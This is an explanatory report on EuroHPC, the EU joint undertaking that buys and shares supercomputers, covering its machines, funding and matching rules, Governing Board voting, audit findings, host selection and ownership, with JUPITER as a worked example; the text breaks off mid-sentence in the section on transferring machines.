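# EuroHPC as a model for states sharing AI computing power

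## What EuroHPC is and which computers it shares

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC, or "EuroHPC JU" in its own publications) is a European Union body that buys supercomputers together with European governments and divides up the computing time on them. It has existed since 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. By August 2026 it had procured twelve machines in twelve countries and had begun to order more for AI. The EU budget and national budgets both pay for each machine, and no single government controls all of its time. EuroHPC is therefore a working example, with eight years of rules and disputes to study, for states that want AI computing power but cannot afford it alone.

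### Supercomputers and their speed

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. A node contains general-purpose processors (CPUs) and, in most recent machines, graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, is at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. According to EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), it contains roughly 24,000 NVIDIA chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU in one package.

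Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is a million billion (10^15) flops, and an exaflop is a thousand times more (10^18). EUbusiness likens an exaflop to the combined power of a million smartphones. *EuroHPC JU Systems*, a guide from Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, ENCCS, defines a petascale machine as one that reaches at least 10^15 flops, a pre-exascale machine at least 10^17, and an exascale machine at least 10^18.

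The TOP500, the usual yardstick for supercomputers, ranks the world's fastest known machines twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations, a test called LINPACK. A machine's result is always lower than its theoretical peak. JUPITER, for example, has a theoretical peak of 1,226 petaflops and sustains 1,000, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*.

The TOP500 is a poor measure of AI performance because it counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, as heise online notes in *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*. Climate models and fluid simulations often need that precision, but developers train neural networks mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which a GPU can process much faster. Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine in Bologna, reaches 241 petaflops on LINPACK, yet EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers* lists its GPUs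 at up to 10 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, some forty times as much. Buyers and makers of AI machines advertise the larger kind of figure. EuroHPC JU (2026), for example, announced a new machine for Luxembourg with about a thousand GPUs and an "AI peak performance" of over 20 exaflops. This does not make it twenty times as fast as JUPITER, whose one exaflop was measured with 64-bit numbers.

Training a large AI model takes many linked chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. A trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, fill 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times that for working data. The GPUs on order for Alice Recoque, a EuroHPC machine in France, will have 432 gigabytes each. To finish in weeks, developers split the training data among thousands of chips, which exchange corrections after each small step so that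 they all continue from the same model. If the network is slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Ten small machines in ten countries are therefore a weak substitute for one machine ten times the size, even if their combined speed is the same.

### Why states buy together

Norway's case shows why a country might want to share a supercomputer. It is one of six countries backing LUMI-AI, a machine on order for Kajaani in Finland with a budget of €387.8 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Norway's part is €20.4 million, about 5%. Sigma2, which buys supercomputing for Norwegian research, reports in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) that this share alone provides more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, the country's most powerful machine.

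This comparison makes pooling look slightly better than it is, because LUMI-AI will have newer chips than Olivia, and Norway could have bought newer chips by itself. But it could not have bought a machine of LUMI-AI's size for €20 million. A country that contributes to a shared EuroHPC machine gets a share of the computing time rather than particular racks. A Norwegian team can therefore, in principle, run one job for a few hours on far more than a twentieth of the machine, as long as Norway's use over the year stays within its share.

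Supercomputers also age fast. LUMI, the current machine at Kajaani, ranked ninth in the world in November 2025 and eleventh a year later, although nothing had gone wrong with it. A country with shares in several machines can spread its purchases over time, instead of buying alone and putting its money into one machine of a single generation.

### A legal body with states as members

A joint undertaking is a legal body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research or technology programme with states or industry. It has its own staff and budget and can sign contracts in its own name. Unlike an informal agreement among ministries, it can also own a supercomputer. EuroHPC currently operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), a law adopted by the member states' ministers in the Council of the EU, which establishes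 it until the end of 2033.

The European Union is a member of EuroHPC, represented by the European Commission. The members also include the Participating States, which are EU countries and associated countries (non-EU countries that have joined an EU funding programme such as Horizon Europe by agreement). *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) counts Switzerland, which joined in November 2025, as the 38th Participating State.

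The regulation also admits two industry associations. ETP4HPC brings together companies and research centres that develop supercomputing technology. DAIRO, called the Big Data Value Association until 2020, does the same for data, AI and robotics. Both contribute expertise and research investment, but only the Union and the Participating States sit on the Governing Board, which decides what to buy and where to put it.

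### From PRACE to the AI amendments

European countries shared supercomputers before EuroHPC existed, through the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), which started in 2010. A few countries with large national machines, mainly Germany, France, Italy and Spain, set aside time on them, and researchers from all the member countries competed for that time on scientific merit. Each host country chose and paid for its own machines, and PRACE had no common fund to buy new ones.

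In March 2017 seven governments (France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) signed a declaration in Rome committing to build a joint European supercomputing infrastructure. Council Regulation 2018/1488 created EuroHPC the following year. Countries now pool money to buy computers, whereas under PRACE they lent out time on computers they had already bought.

The new body started with eight machines. HPCwire's *EuroHPC lays out a roadmap for almost all of its new systems* (2021) describes five petascale machines, which EuroHPC owns jointly with the hosts, and three pre-exascale ones that it owns outright. Regulation 2021/1173 replaced the founding law in July 2021, tied EuroHPC to the EU's 2021–2027 budget and extended its work to quantum computers. Two amendments followed:

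- Regulation 2024/1732 added the AI Factories, centres that open EuroHPC machines to start-ups and smaller firms for AI work.
- Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, added AI gigafactories and more work on quantum technology, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that day.

### The machines

The first eight machines are still labelled by speed, as petascale or pre-exascale. The law divides later ones into high-end and mid-range supercomputers, which have different funding rates and ownership rules. Daedalus in Greece is classed as mid-range, yet it is more than ten times as fast as some of the petascale machines.

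| Machine | Country | Class | Speed in petaflops (LINPACK unless marked) | Status and TOP500 rank, November 2026 | Hosting entity or consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | High-end, exascale | 1,000 | Operational, 5th | Jülich Supercomputing Centre |
| LUMI | Finland | Pre-exascale | 379.7 | Operational, 11th | CSC, with the LUMI consortium |
| Leonardo | Italy | Pre-exascale | 241.2 | Operational, 13th | CINECA |
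| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Pre-exascale | 175.3 and 40.1 (two partitions) | Operational, 18th and 68th | Barcelona Supercomputing Center |
| Daedalus | Greece | Mid-range | 85.7 | Operational, 34th | GRNET |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | Mid-range | 66.8 | Operational, 45th | NAISS |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | Petascale | Above 4.4 | Operational, 190th | LuxProvide |
| Karolina | Czechia | Petascale | Above 4.4 | Operational, 266th | IT4Innovations |
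| Discoverer | Bulgaria | Petascale | 4.4 | Operational, 339th | Sofia Tech Park |
| Deucalion | Portugal | Petascale | About 7.4 (sum of three partitions) | Operational, 377th | Minho Advanced Computing Centre |
| Vega | Slovenia | Petascale | Below 4.4 in each of two partitions | Operational, 389th and 464th | IZUM |
| Alice Recoque | France | High-end, exascale | 1,000 (expected) | Due in 2027 | Jules Verne consortium: France, Netherlands, Greece |
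| LUMI-AI | Finland | AI-optimised | Ten times LUMI's AI capacity | On order, due in 2027 | Consortium: Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway, Poland |
| IT4LIA | Italy | AI-optimised | 160,000 (AI peak) | On order since April 2026 | CINECA, with partners in Slovenia and Austria |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade | Spain | AI upgrade | – | Installation from early 2026 | Consortium; Spain, Portugal and Türkiye pay |
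| MeluXina-AI | Luxembourg | AI-optimised | 20,000 (AI peak) | Installation from autumn 2026 | LuxProvide |
| HammerHAI | Germany | AI-optimised | 15,000 (AI peak) | Start planned for second half of 2026 | Single host: Stuttgart's HLRS |
| Mimer | Sweden | AI-optimised | – | Installation from 2026 | Single host: NAISS |

The ranks come from EuroHPC JU's own list of its machines. The TOP500 orders machines by speed, so a rank also puts a bound on a machine's speed where there is no single figure for it. MeluXina and Karolina must be faster than Discoverer, and each half of Vega must be slower. A hosting entity may act for its own country or for a hosting consortium, so the name of one centre does not mean that only one country paid. In June 2026 EuroHPC inaugurated an extra partition of Leonardo called LISA, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global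 rankings* (2026) lists as a separate new entry.

EuroHPC's capacity is very unevenly spread. Excluding LISA, its six fastest machines total about 1,990 petaflops, half of which comes from JUPITER. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that leads the November list, reaches 2,198 petaflops by itself, according to TOP500 (2026). JUPITER is one of five exascale machines on the list and the only one in Europe until Alice Recoque arrives. The list covers only machines whose owners submit results, which many companies with large AI clusters do not do. Balci thinks it dramatically understates China's capacity.

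Most of the computing chips come from American designers. JUPITER, Leonardo, Daedalus, Arrhenius and the GPU side of MareNostrum 5 run on NVIDIA GPUs, while LUMI uses AMD's and Alice Recoque will too. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC aims to develop a more resilient supply chain that includes European technology. A smaller module of JUPITER uses a processor from the European firm SiPearl, and the Italian AI machine will have a section with chips from Axelera AI, a Dutch company. The members pool money and computing time, but they still depend on outside suppliers for the hardware that matters most for AI.

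The six AI contracts signed between January and August 2026 total about €972 million, half of it from EuroHPC. They range from €29.8 million for the machine of Sweden's Mimer AI Factory (EuroHPC JU, 2026) to €387.8 million for LUMI-AI. The three most expensive projects all have partners from several countries: LUMI-AI, the Italian machine at €290 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and the MareNostrum 5 upgrade. *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) puts the cost of that upgrade at about €129 million. The three least expensive are national projects. This pattern would fit governments teaming up when a machine is too expensive for one country, but six contracts are weak evidence. Italy's research ministry is the only national funder named for the Italian machine, so its partners may share the services more than the cost. Germany paid the national half of HammerHAI,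 a €55 million machine (EuroHPC JU, 2026), without foreign partners, though it could surely have afforded more.

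## Who pays and who votes

The EU and the Participating States pay for almost everything EuroHPC buys, and each side holds half the votes on its Governing Board. The industry associations have promised large sums but delivered very little.

### The EU's money and the matching rule

A 2021 Council of the EU regulation allowed EuroHPC to receive up to €3.08 billion from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised this cap to €4.12 billion. The main condition is still that the Participating States together contribute at least as much as the EU. Up to €92 million of the EU's money goes to EuroHPC's administration, for which the states pay nothing.

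The matching rule applies to the states as a group, and no country has its own quota. Each government decides how much to pay, mainly by choosing which machines to support. Researchers in a country that supports none can still apply for computing time that the EU has paid for. The rule therefore protects the EU budget better than it protects the governments that pay most.

Some of the "national" money also comes from the EU. If a member state spends its EU regional development funds on a EuroHPC machine, the amount counts as that state's own contribution. In 2021 the Council of the EU excluded the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, from this arrangement. The Council reversed this in 2026, letting member states pay their national contributions from the fund if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August of that year. When a government uses these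 sources, the EU may pay for well over half of a machine, so the national match is a weaker test of a country's willingness to pay than it looks.

Since 2026 the EU has also been able to add money from the same programmes above the €4.12 billion cap, if one or more of the other members match the extra amount.

### What each EU programme pays for

EuroHPC draws on three EU programmes and has no budget line of its own for supercomputers. Horizon Europe funds research, Digital Europe funds digital equipment and skills, and the Connecting Europe Facility funds transport, energy and telecommunications networks.

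| Programme | Cap in 2021 (€ million) | Cap since January 2026 (€ million) | Use under the 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe | 1,981.3 | 2,142.3 | Buying, upgrading and running machines; joining up their services; training |
| Horizon Europe | 900 | 1,660 | Research and innovation grants |
| Connecting Europe Facility | 200 | 320 | Fast data links between computing centres |

Almost three quarters of the 2026 increase comes from Horizon Europe, although Digital Europe was the programme meant for buying machines. The Council of the European Union also deleted the three paragraphs that set out what each programme's money was for, and it now calls the split between the programmes indicative. Each programme's own regulation still limits how EuroHPC can spend the money, but EuroHPC has more discretion than before.

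EuroHPC had begun to mix funding sources earlier. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), it chose seven hosts for AI Factories in December 2024 and awarded them about €653 million from Digital Europe and €112 million from Horizon Europe. To free this money, it cancelled or postponed other planned investments.

### How much of a machine the EU pays for

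The EU's maximum share depends on the class of machine. For high-end supercomputers and quantum computers, the Council of the EU allows the EU to pay up to 50% of the purchase cost and up to 50% of the running costs. For mid-range machines, both ceilings are 35%. Industrial-grade supercomputers have extra security and confidentiality for company users, and EuroHPC buys them together with private partners. The EU may pay up to 35% of their purchase cost and none of their running costs.

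The example below uses invented round numbers. It assumes that each machine runs for five years, that annual running costs are a tenth of the purchase price, and that the EU pays the maximum.

| | High-end | Mid-range | Industrial-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €400 million | €40 million | €40 million |
| Running costs over five years | €200 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| EU pays towards purchase | €200 million | €14 million | €14 million |
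| EU pays towards running costs | €100 million | €7 million | Nothing |
| Left for others to pay | €300 million | €39 million | €46 million |
| EU share of the total | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The host country or hosting consortium pays the rest of the cost of the high-end and mid-range machines, and the private partners pay the rest for the industrial-grade machine. The EU receives computing time in return for its contribution.

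These rates favour large machines. Each euro that a government puts into the high-end machine brings in up to one euro from the EU, while a euro for the mid-range machine brings in about 54 cents. The rates also help total national funding match EU funding, because every mid-range machine brings in more national money than EU money. EuroHPC needs such a surplus to offset its grants for early-stage quantum research, which attract no national money because the EU has had to cover 100% of their eligible costs since 2026. For AI gigafactories, which private consortia will run, the EU can contribute at most 17% of the investment in computing infrastructure.

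### Contributions in kind

Members can also contribute by paying some costs directly instead of giving the money to EuroHPC. For a state, these are mostly the running costs of a machine that EuroHPC owns. If the centre that operates the high-end machine in the example spends €40 million a year on electricity, staff and maintenance, and the EU covers half, the other €20 million counts as an in-kind contribution from the countries that support the centre.

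The in-kind contribution of companies and research centres in the industry associations is the part of their spending on joint projects that is not reimbursed. For example, if a company has €1 million in eligible costs, and EuroHPC and a national ministry each reimburse €300,000, its in-kind contribution is the remaining €400,000. A company that recovers all its costs contributes nothing by this measure, even if its work was useful to the project.

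Contributors report the costs of their in-kind contributions themselves and could exaggerate them, so the Council of the EU set out several checks. The contributor calculates the costs with its usual accounting methods, in line with national and international standards. A national audit authority or an independent auditor, whom the contributor may appoint, then certifies them. If doubts remain after certification, EuroHPC may verify the valuation method and, as a last step, audit it. Members report each year's contributions to the Governing Board by 31 January of the following year.

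A member state may give EuroHPC some of its own supercomputer time for start-ups and small firms to use, but under the 2026 amendment this does not reduce what the state owes. This rule avoids disputes over how much the time is worth, but it also removes the most obvious reason for a state to donate it.

### Vetoes over research money

EuroHPC also funds research, for example on processors and software, and governments keep tighter control of their money here. Each Participating State first indicates how much it expects to spend in the coming year. EuroHPC then invites proposals, and an evaluation committee ranks them. The Governing Board selects projects from this ranking and may depart from it only in justified cases. If a winning project has partners in several countries, EuroHPC pays part of the costs, and each state may top up the grants of its own partners.

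At this stage every state can veto EuroHPC's use of its national contribution to top up funding for an applicant on its own territory if the project does not fit its national priorities. It has no veto over what other states pay their own applicants.

### If members do not pay

When a member falls behind on its payments, EuroHPC's Executive Director sends a written notice and sets a deadline. If the member misses the deadline, the Governing Board decides whether to expel it or take other measures. Under the Statutes annexed to the EU Council's regulation on EuroHPC, the member also loses its votes until it pays. The other members do not have to cover the unpaid amount.

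The Commission can go further if states or private members contribute late, only in part or not at all. It may reduce, suspend or end the EU's contribution, or start to wind up EuroHPC. It must still let members recover eligible costs incurred before its decision. This power would be hard to use against a single debtor, because a cut in EU funding would also hurt the countries that had paid.

### What the auditors found

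The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, has reported for several years that contributions to EuroHPC fall short of their targets. It signed off the accounts for 2024 and criticised the contributions separately. The European Court of Auditors' figures run to the end of 2024:

| Contributor | First programme: target | First programme: supplied | 2021–2027: target | 2021–2027: supplied |
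|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €536 million | €477.4 million (89%) | €3,151.3 million | €915.2 million (29%) |
| Participating States | €476 million | €231.5 million (49%) | €2,989.3 million | €139.8 million (5%) |
| Private members | €420 million | €20 million (5%) | €900 million | €2.8 million (0.3%) |

The targets predate the 2026 increase. The EU's target is the original cap plus money from the United Kingdom, minus a small budget cut, which leaves it slightly above the cap. The states' target is the original cap minus the administrative costs.

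The states' shortfall under the first programme is largely due to timing and bookkeeping. Governments report many of their costs only when a project ends, and the figures leave out money they paid directly to contractors and grant holders. The auditors found that the states' legal commitments were in line with the target. Of the €231.5 million, €179.6 million was cash for supercomputers and €51.9 million was running costs. The in-kind system is slow, and six years after EuroHPC was created, none of those running costs had been validated.

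The 5% for 2021–2027 is harder to judge. The auditors attribute it partly to the shift of money towards AI Factories, which delayed other purchases. The six AI contracts signed by August 2026 support this explanation, since they rely on roughly €486 million from sources other than EuroHPC, more than three times what the states had supplied by the end of 2024. But the states are still far short of the amount they must match, which has risen with the higher EU cap.

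By the end of 2023, private members had supplied €18.4 million of the €420 million promised under the first programme, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success in securing private resources* (2024). They added less than €2 million the following year. The current target is more than double the first, but EuroHPC's rules make it practically unreachable because private members can contribute only through innovation grants. They have no part in buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. Innovation projects account for only about 3% of EuroHPC's Horizon Europe funds, according to the European Court of Auditors.

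Three per cent of the original €900 million from Horizon Europe is €27 million. With grants of that size, by a rough calculation, companies would have to bear more than €30 of costs for every euro they received to reach their target. The auditors have asked for either the target or the funding rules to be changed. The Council of the European Union changed neither in January 2026, although it rewrote much of the rest.

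The auditors think the gap threatens EuroHPC's aim of working closely with the private sector, but it has not left EuroHPC short of cash for machines. EuroHPC held a surplus of €904.7 million at the end of 2024, up from €840.7 million a year before. It struggled to spend the money. It used only 19% of its 2024 payment budget for Digital Europe, and 14 of the 39 staff posts that it should have filled by the end of 2023 were still vacant a year later. When a body relies on pooled money, having too few staff to place contracts can be as serious as having too few contributions.

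### How the Governing Board votes

The Commission and the Participating States each send one representative to the Governing Board. The representatives try to reach consensus and vote only if they fail. The EU then has 50% of the votes, which it must cast as a block. The states share the other 50%, and their shares depend on the subject.

| Subject | Which states vote | Support needed besides the EU's |
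|---|---|---|
| Administration, new members, rules for using the EU's computing time | All, with equal votes | Half of the states |
| Plans for new machines and choice of hosts | EU member states only | 55% of them, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a machine, and its later transfer or sale | Those that pay for the machine, in proportion to their contributions | Half of their combined votes |
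| Research, skills and data links | All equally, then EU member states in a second round | 55% of all states, then the same majority as for hosts |

The EU can block any of these decisions but cannot make one alone. If a state is absent from a vote on administration or tenders, the effect is the same as voting no, because the required majority is a share of all votes, not just those cast.

On administrative matters, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's, and a decision needs the support of the EU and at least 19 of the 38 Participating States. For choosing hosts, the board uses a qualified majority based on both the number of countries and their population, similar to the rule for most EU laws. All 27 EU members take part, so at least 15 must vote in favour. Germany, France and Italy have well over 35% of the EU's population between them, so they can block a decision that all the others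 support. Small countries also have some protection, because the largest states cannot reach 15 votes without them.

Once the board has chosen a host, the states that do not pay for the machine lose their say over it. The Council of the EU requires 75% of all votes to approve a tender. Suppose countries A, B and C pay €180 million, €90 million and €30 million to cover the €300 million national part of the high-end machine in the example. Out of 100 votes, the EU has 50, A has 30, B has 15 and C has 5. The EU and A can approve a tender with 80 votes. The EU, B and C have only 70, so A can block any tender, while B and C cannot block one even together. A small partner in a consortium therefore gets computing time and a vote, but little power over what the consortium buys.

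If a single country pays the whole national part, it holds all 50 of the states' votes, so it and the Commission must agree on every decision. The EU keeps 50% of the votes even for a mid-range machine, where it pays no more than 35% of the cost. In-kind contributions also earn votes, but only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. Without this certification, a host could gain votes by overestimating its future electricity bills.

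Under the rules, an associated country such as Norway has no formal vote on where a machine goes, but it does vote on tenders for a machine it helps to pay for. The Council of the European Union used much the same model for AI gigafactories. EU member states choose the consortia by qualified majority, and the states that fund a site vote in proportion to their contributions on matters concerning its public oversight body.

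### Leaving EuroHPC

Any member can leave without anyone's consent by notifying the Executive Director, and its departure becomes final after six months. EuroHPC continues if one state leaves, but it must wind up if the EU or all the other members leave. It would transfer its machines to the centres that host them, in return for the machines' remaining value, or sell or scrap them.

A departing state still owes its share of whatever EuroHPC approved or committed to before it gave notice. If country B in the example has promised €90 million and gives notice after paying €40 million, it would presumably still owe the remaining €50 million, because EuroHPC bought the machine relying on that promise. But it would owe nothing for a new machine that the board approved in the six months between notice and departure.

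A member's liability for EuroHPC's debts is limited to its own contributions. This limit has some practical value, because the European Court of Auditors drew attention to advances that EuroHPC had paid to a supplier with uncertain finances, which could cost EuroHPC up to €88.4 million. The Statutes give departing members no right to a refund. If EuroHPC has money left when it winds up, only the countries that are still members share it.

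## How a host is chosen and who owns the machine

EuroHPC has no computing centres of its own. It buys a machine and places it with a national centre, the hosting entity, which runs it under contract. EuroHPC chooses the host before it invites computer makers to bid, so the host helps specify the machine. JUPITER is a good example of the process because Germany hosts it alone and it has passed every stage except disposal.

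### The call for hosts

The Governing Board first adds a new machine to its annual work programme. It then approves a call for expressions of interest, an open invitation to centres that want to host it. In November 2021, EuroHPC JU amended that year's work plan so that it could issue such a call for mid-range machines.

Jülich won EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of a Hosting Entity* (2021), which was open from 17 December 2021 to 14 February 2022. EuroHPC JU offered to pay up to half of the machine's total cost, with a ceiling of €250 million. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of a Hosting Entity* (2022) raised the ceiling to €300 million for a second exascale machine. In a parallel call for mid-range machines, EuroHPC JU offered at most €120 million for all of them together.

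Applicants to host the first exascale machine needed a site that could power a system of 20 to 25 megawatts and had 700 square metres of unbroken floor space, according to Data Center Dynamics' *MareNostrum 5 supercomputer tender re-opens*. EuroHPC would not pay to build a site but might pay part of the cost of adapting one. These terms and the eight-week application period favoured countries that already had a large centre or firm plans for one.

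### The selection criteria

Independent experts evaluate the applications, and the Governing Board makes the choice. In Article 9 of the 2021 regulation, the Council of the EU listed six criteria:

- whether the application meets the general system specifications in the call;
- the total cost of ownership (the cost of buying the machine and running it over its whole life), with an accurate estimate of the running costs and a way to verify them;
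- the centre's experience in installing and operating similar systems;
- the quality of its building, IT equipment, security and data links to the rest of the EU;
- the quality of service it can offer users;
- a document proving that the host's government, or the governments in the hosting consortium, will pay every part of the total cost that the EU does not.

The listed factors have no weights, and the board may consider others. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of Hosting Entities* describes the petascale part of the first round. The outside experts in that round worked from a common guide. EuroHPC published its answers to applicants' questions instead of replying privately. An applicant that thinks EuroHPC treated it unfairly can also complain to the European Ombudsman.

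The sixth criterion puts most of the financial risk on the host country. The EU's contribution is capped, but the national commitment lasts until EuroHPC transfers, sells or scraps the machine. If higher electricity prices raised JUPITER's lifetime cost from €500 million to €560 million, the EU would still pay no more than €250 million, and Germany would have to pay the extra €60 million. Germany should get some more computing time in return, because the EU's share of the time depends on its share of the total cost, which would fall from 50% to about 45%.

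### Only in the EU, and a five-year wait

Every EuroHPC supercomputer must be located in an EU member state. Norway and Switzerland can help pay for a machine but cannot host one. The Council gave no reason for this rule. One likely reason is that the contract with the host is subject to EU law and the EU's court, and EuroHPC could enforce it less easily outside the Union.

A country that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine must also wait at least five years after EuroHPC selected it before competing for the next generation of such machines. For quantum computers, the minimum wait is two years. The Council of the EU wanted a balanced distribution of machines across the Union. The rule applies to the whole country, so Jülich's success in 2022 also shut out Germany's other two national centres, in Stuttgart and near Munich.

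The waiting period starts when a host is selected, so Germany can compete again from June 2027, less than two years after JUPITER's inauguration. But EuroHPC must normally launch its last tenders by the end of 2027. The rule therefore nearly limits each country to one high-end or mid-range machine in the current EU budget period.

The five-year rule is still in force, unchanged by the 2024 and 2026 amendments, but it matters much less than it did. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) created a separate class of AI-optimised supercomputers, and the rule, as worded, covers only the high-end and mid-range classes. EuroHPC could therefore order an AI machine for Stuttgart in 2026, four years after choosing Jülich.

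The same amendment made it easier to upgrade existing machines. Under the 2021 rules, a host could apply for only one upgrade, between one and three years after its selection, costing at most 30% of the original purchase price. The Council of the European Union removed all three limits. It also added selection criteria for AI machines, including plans for supporting start-ups and a fast connection to an established data centre. All six AI contracts that EuroHPC signed between January and August 2026 went to countries that already had one of its machines, so the rule meant to spread machines around Europe has had little effect on where the new AI capacity goes.

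### The hosting agreement

EuroHPC and the chosen centre must sign a hosting agreement before the purchase begins. Applicants can see the terms in advance. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft for mid-range machines, covers both sides' duties from the purchase to the end of operations. According to EuroHPC JU's decision on the AI-optimised machines, the Governing Board approved a model agreement before EuroHPC signed with the hosts.

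The agreement covers liability, service quality, energy efficiency, the national share of the costs and how the host counts computing time. An agreement for a high-end supercomputer in Law Insider, an online contract database, also includes the host's original application as an integral part. A centre that promises too much to win is therefore contractually bound by those promises.

The host runs the machine, reports what it costs and counts the hours used by its own country's researchers and by everyone else. The Council of the EU requires a certified audit procedure to verify both the costs and the hours. The host sends the Governing Board an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. It should also keep a high-end machine separate from its national systems, as far as possible, so that it cannot easily charge the costs of one to the other.

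EU law governs the agreement, and the law of the host's country fills any gaps. The agreement must also give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over everything in it. Article 272 of the EU treaty allows this for contracts signed by or for the Union. A dispute between EuroHPC and Jülich over JUPITER, for example, would go to the EU's court rather than a German one. This protects EuroHPC, whose most valuable property sits in buildings it does not control. The Council required no such clause in the separate agreement under which the governments in a hosting consortium divide their computing time.

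### Buying and testing the machine

EuroHPC then opens a tender for suppliers, with the host's support. For a mid-range machine, the host can run the tender on behalf of both. The tender builds on the specifications in the host's application, so the host has considerable influence over the design. The choice of supplier has still caused disputes. JUPITER's supplier is a consortium of the German company ParTec and Eviden, which is part of the French company Atos.

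When the machine is ready, the host tests whether it meets the requirements in the supplier's contract. Law Insider's *Acceptance of the EuroHPC Sample Clauses* gives the usual procedure. The host, which will have to deal with any faults, agrees on a test method with EuroHPC and carries out the test. EuroHPC's Executive Director can then authorise payment.

JUPITER's schedule slipped repeatedly:

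| Date | Step | Schedule announced at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2021 | Call for hosts opens | Delivery in mid-2023 |
| June 2022 | EuroHPC announces Jülich's selection | – |
| 14 December 2022 | Hosting agreement announced | Installation from 2023 |
| January 2023 | Tender for suppliers opens | – |
| 3 October 2023 | Purchase contract announced | Installation from early 2024, launch in 2024 |
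| 5 September 2025 | Inauguration | – |

JUPITER was inaugurated 39 months after its host was selected. EuroHPC took about 16 of those months to sign a purchase contract, and it had not yet ordered the machine when the original delivery date arrived in mid-2023. Counting to the inauguration slightly overstates the delay, because more than 30 projects had already used JUPITER through an early access programme, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025).

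The early stages have not become faster for AI machines. EuroHPC chose its first AI Factory hosts in December 2024 and signed the six AI contracts 13 to 20 months later. Choosing the host first gives EuroHPC a settled site and a funding commitment before it approaches suppliers, but it requires two competitions, one after the other. This delay is a serious drawback because AI chips become outdated quickly.

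### What JUPITER's €500 million pays for

JUPITER has a maximum budget of €500 million, according to insideHPC's *EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Hosting Agreement for Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2022). EuroHPC provides €250 million. Germany's federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where Jülich lies, provide €125 million each. No other country pays a national contribution. EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an association of Germany's three national centres, jointly manage the computing time.

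The machine accounts for only a little more than half of the €500 million budget. Buying, delivering, installing and maintaining it costs €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023). EuroHPC and the two ministries split this amount in the same proportions as the whole budget. The budget also covers an expected six years of operation, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023).

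This leaves up to €227 million for other costs, or about €38 million a year. Since the purchase contract already includes maintenance, most of this money presumably goes on electricity and staff. For example, a machine that draws 15 megawatts on average uses about 131,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of €150 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost almost €20 million, about half of that €38 million.

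North Rhine-Westphalia's contribution is about six times what Norway is paying for LUMI-AI, but only the federal government votes for Germany on the Governing Board. A regional government can therefore pay a quarter of a machine's cost and still have to rely on its national government, and on its influence over the local centre, to protect its interests.

### Who owns the machine

Ownership depends on the machine's class and does not always match who paid. The Council of the EU set the following rules in 2021, and the Council of the European Union added the AI-optimised class in 2024:

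| Class | Owner | EU's maximum share of computing time | When ownership can change | Who pays for scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | EuroHPC | 50% | Five years after the acceptance test | EuroHPC and host, half each |
| AI-optimised | EuroHPC | 50% | Five years after the test | EuroHPC and host, half each |
| Quantum | EuroHPC | 50% | Four years after the test | EuroHPC and host, half each |
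| Mid-range | EuroHPC and the national authorities | 35% | After full depreciation | Host, after taking over EuroHPC's part |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% | Four years after the test | Private partners |

The first eight EuroHPC machines remain under the rules of the 2018 regulation.

EuroHPC owns all of JUPITER, although Germany pays half the cost. In return, Germany receives votes and half the computing time. For a mid-range machine, EuroHPC owns only a share equal to the EU's share of the purchase price.

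EuroHPC's full ownership of a machine makes little difference to daily operation, which is the host's job. It mainly prevents the host government from selling the machine or keeping it for itself. EuroHPC cannot freely dispose of JUPITER either, because Germany, the machine's only national funder, can block the decision. If a host refused to cooperate, EuroHPC would still depend on the host's building, electricity and staff. It would have to enforce its rights under the hosting agreement, in court if necessary.

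### Transfer, sale or scrapping

Once the minimum period has passed, the Governing Board can transfer a high-end machine to the host, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes over the machine must pay EuroHPC its residual value, meaning what the EU-funded part is still worth. Under Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples*, the parties calculate this value using standard accounting practice. If they have no agreed standard, the value falls in equal steps to zero over five years:

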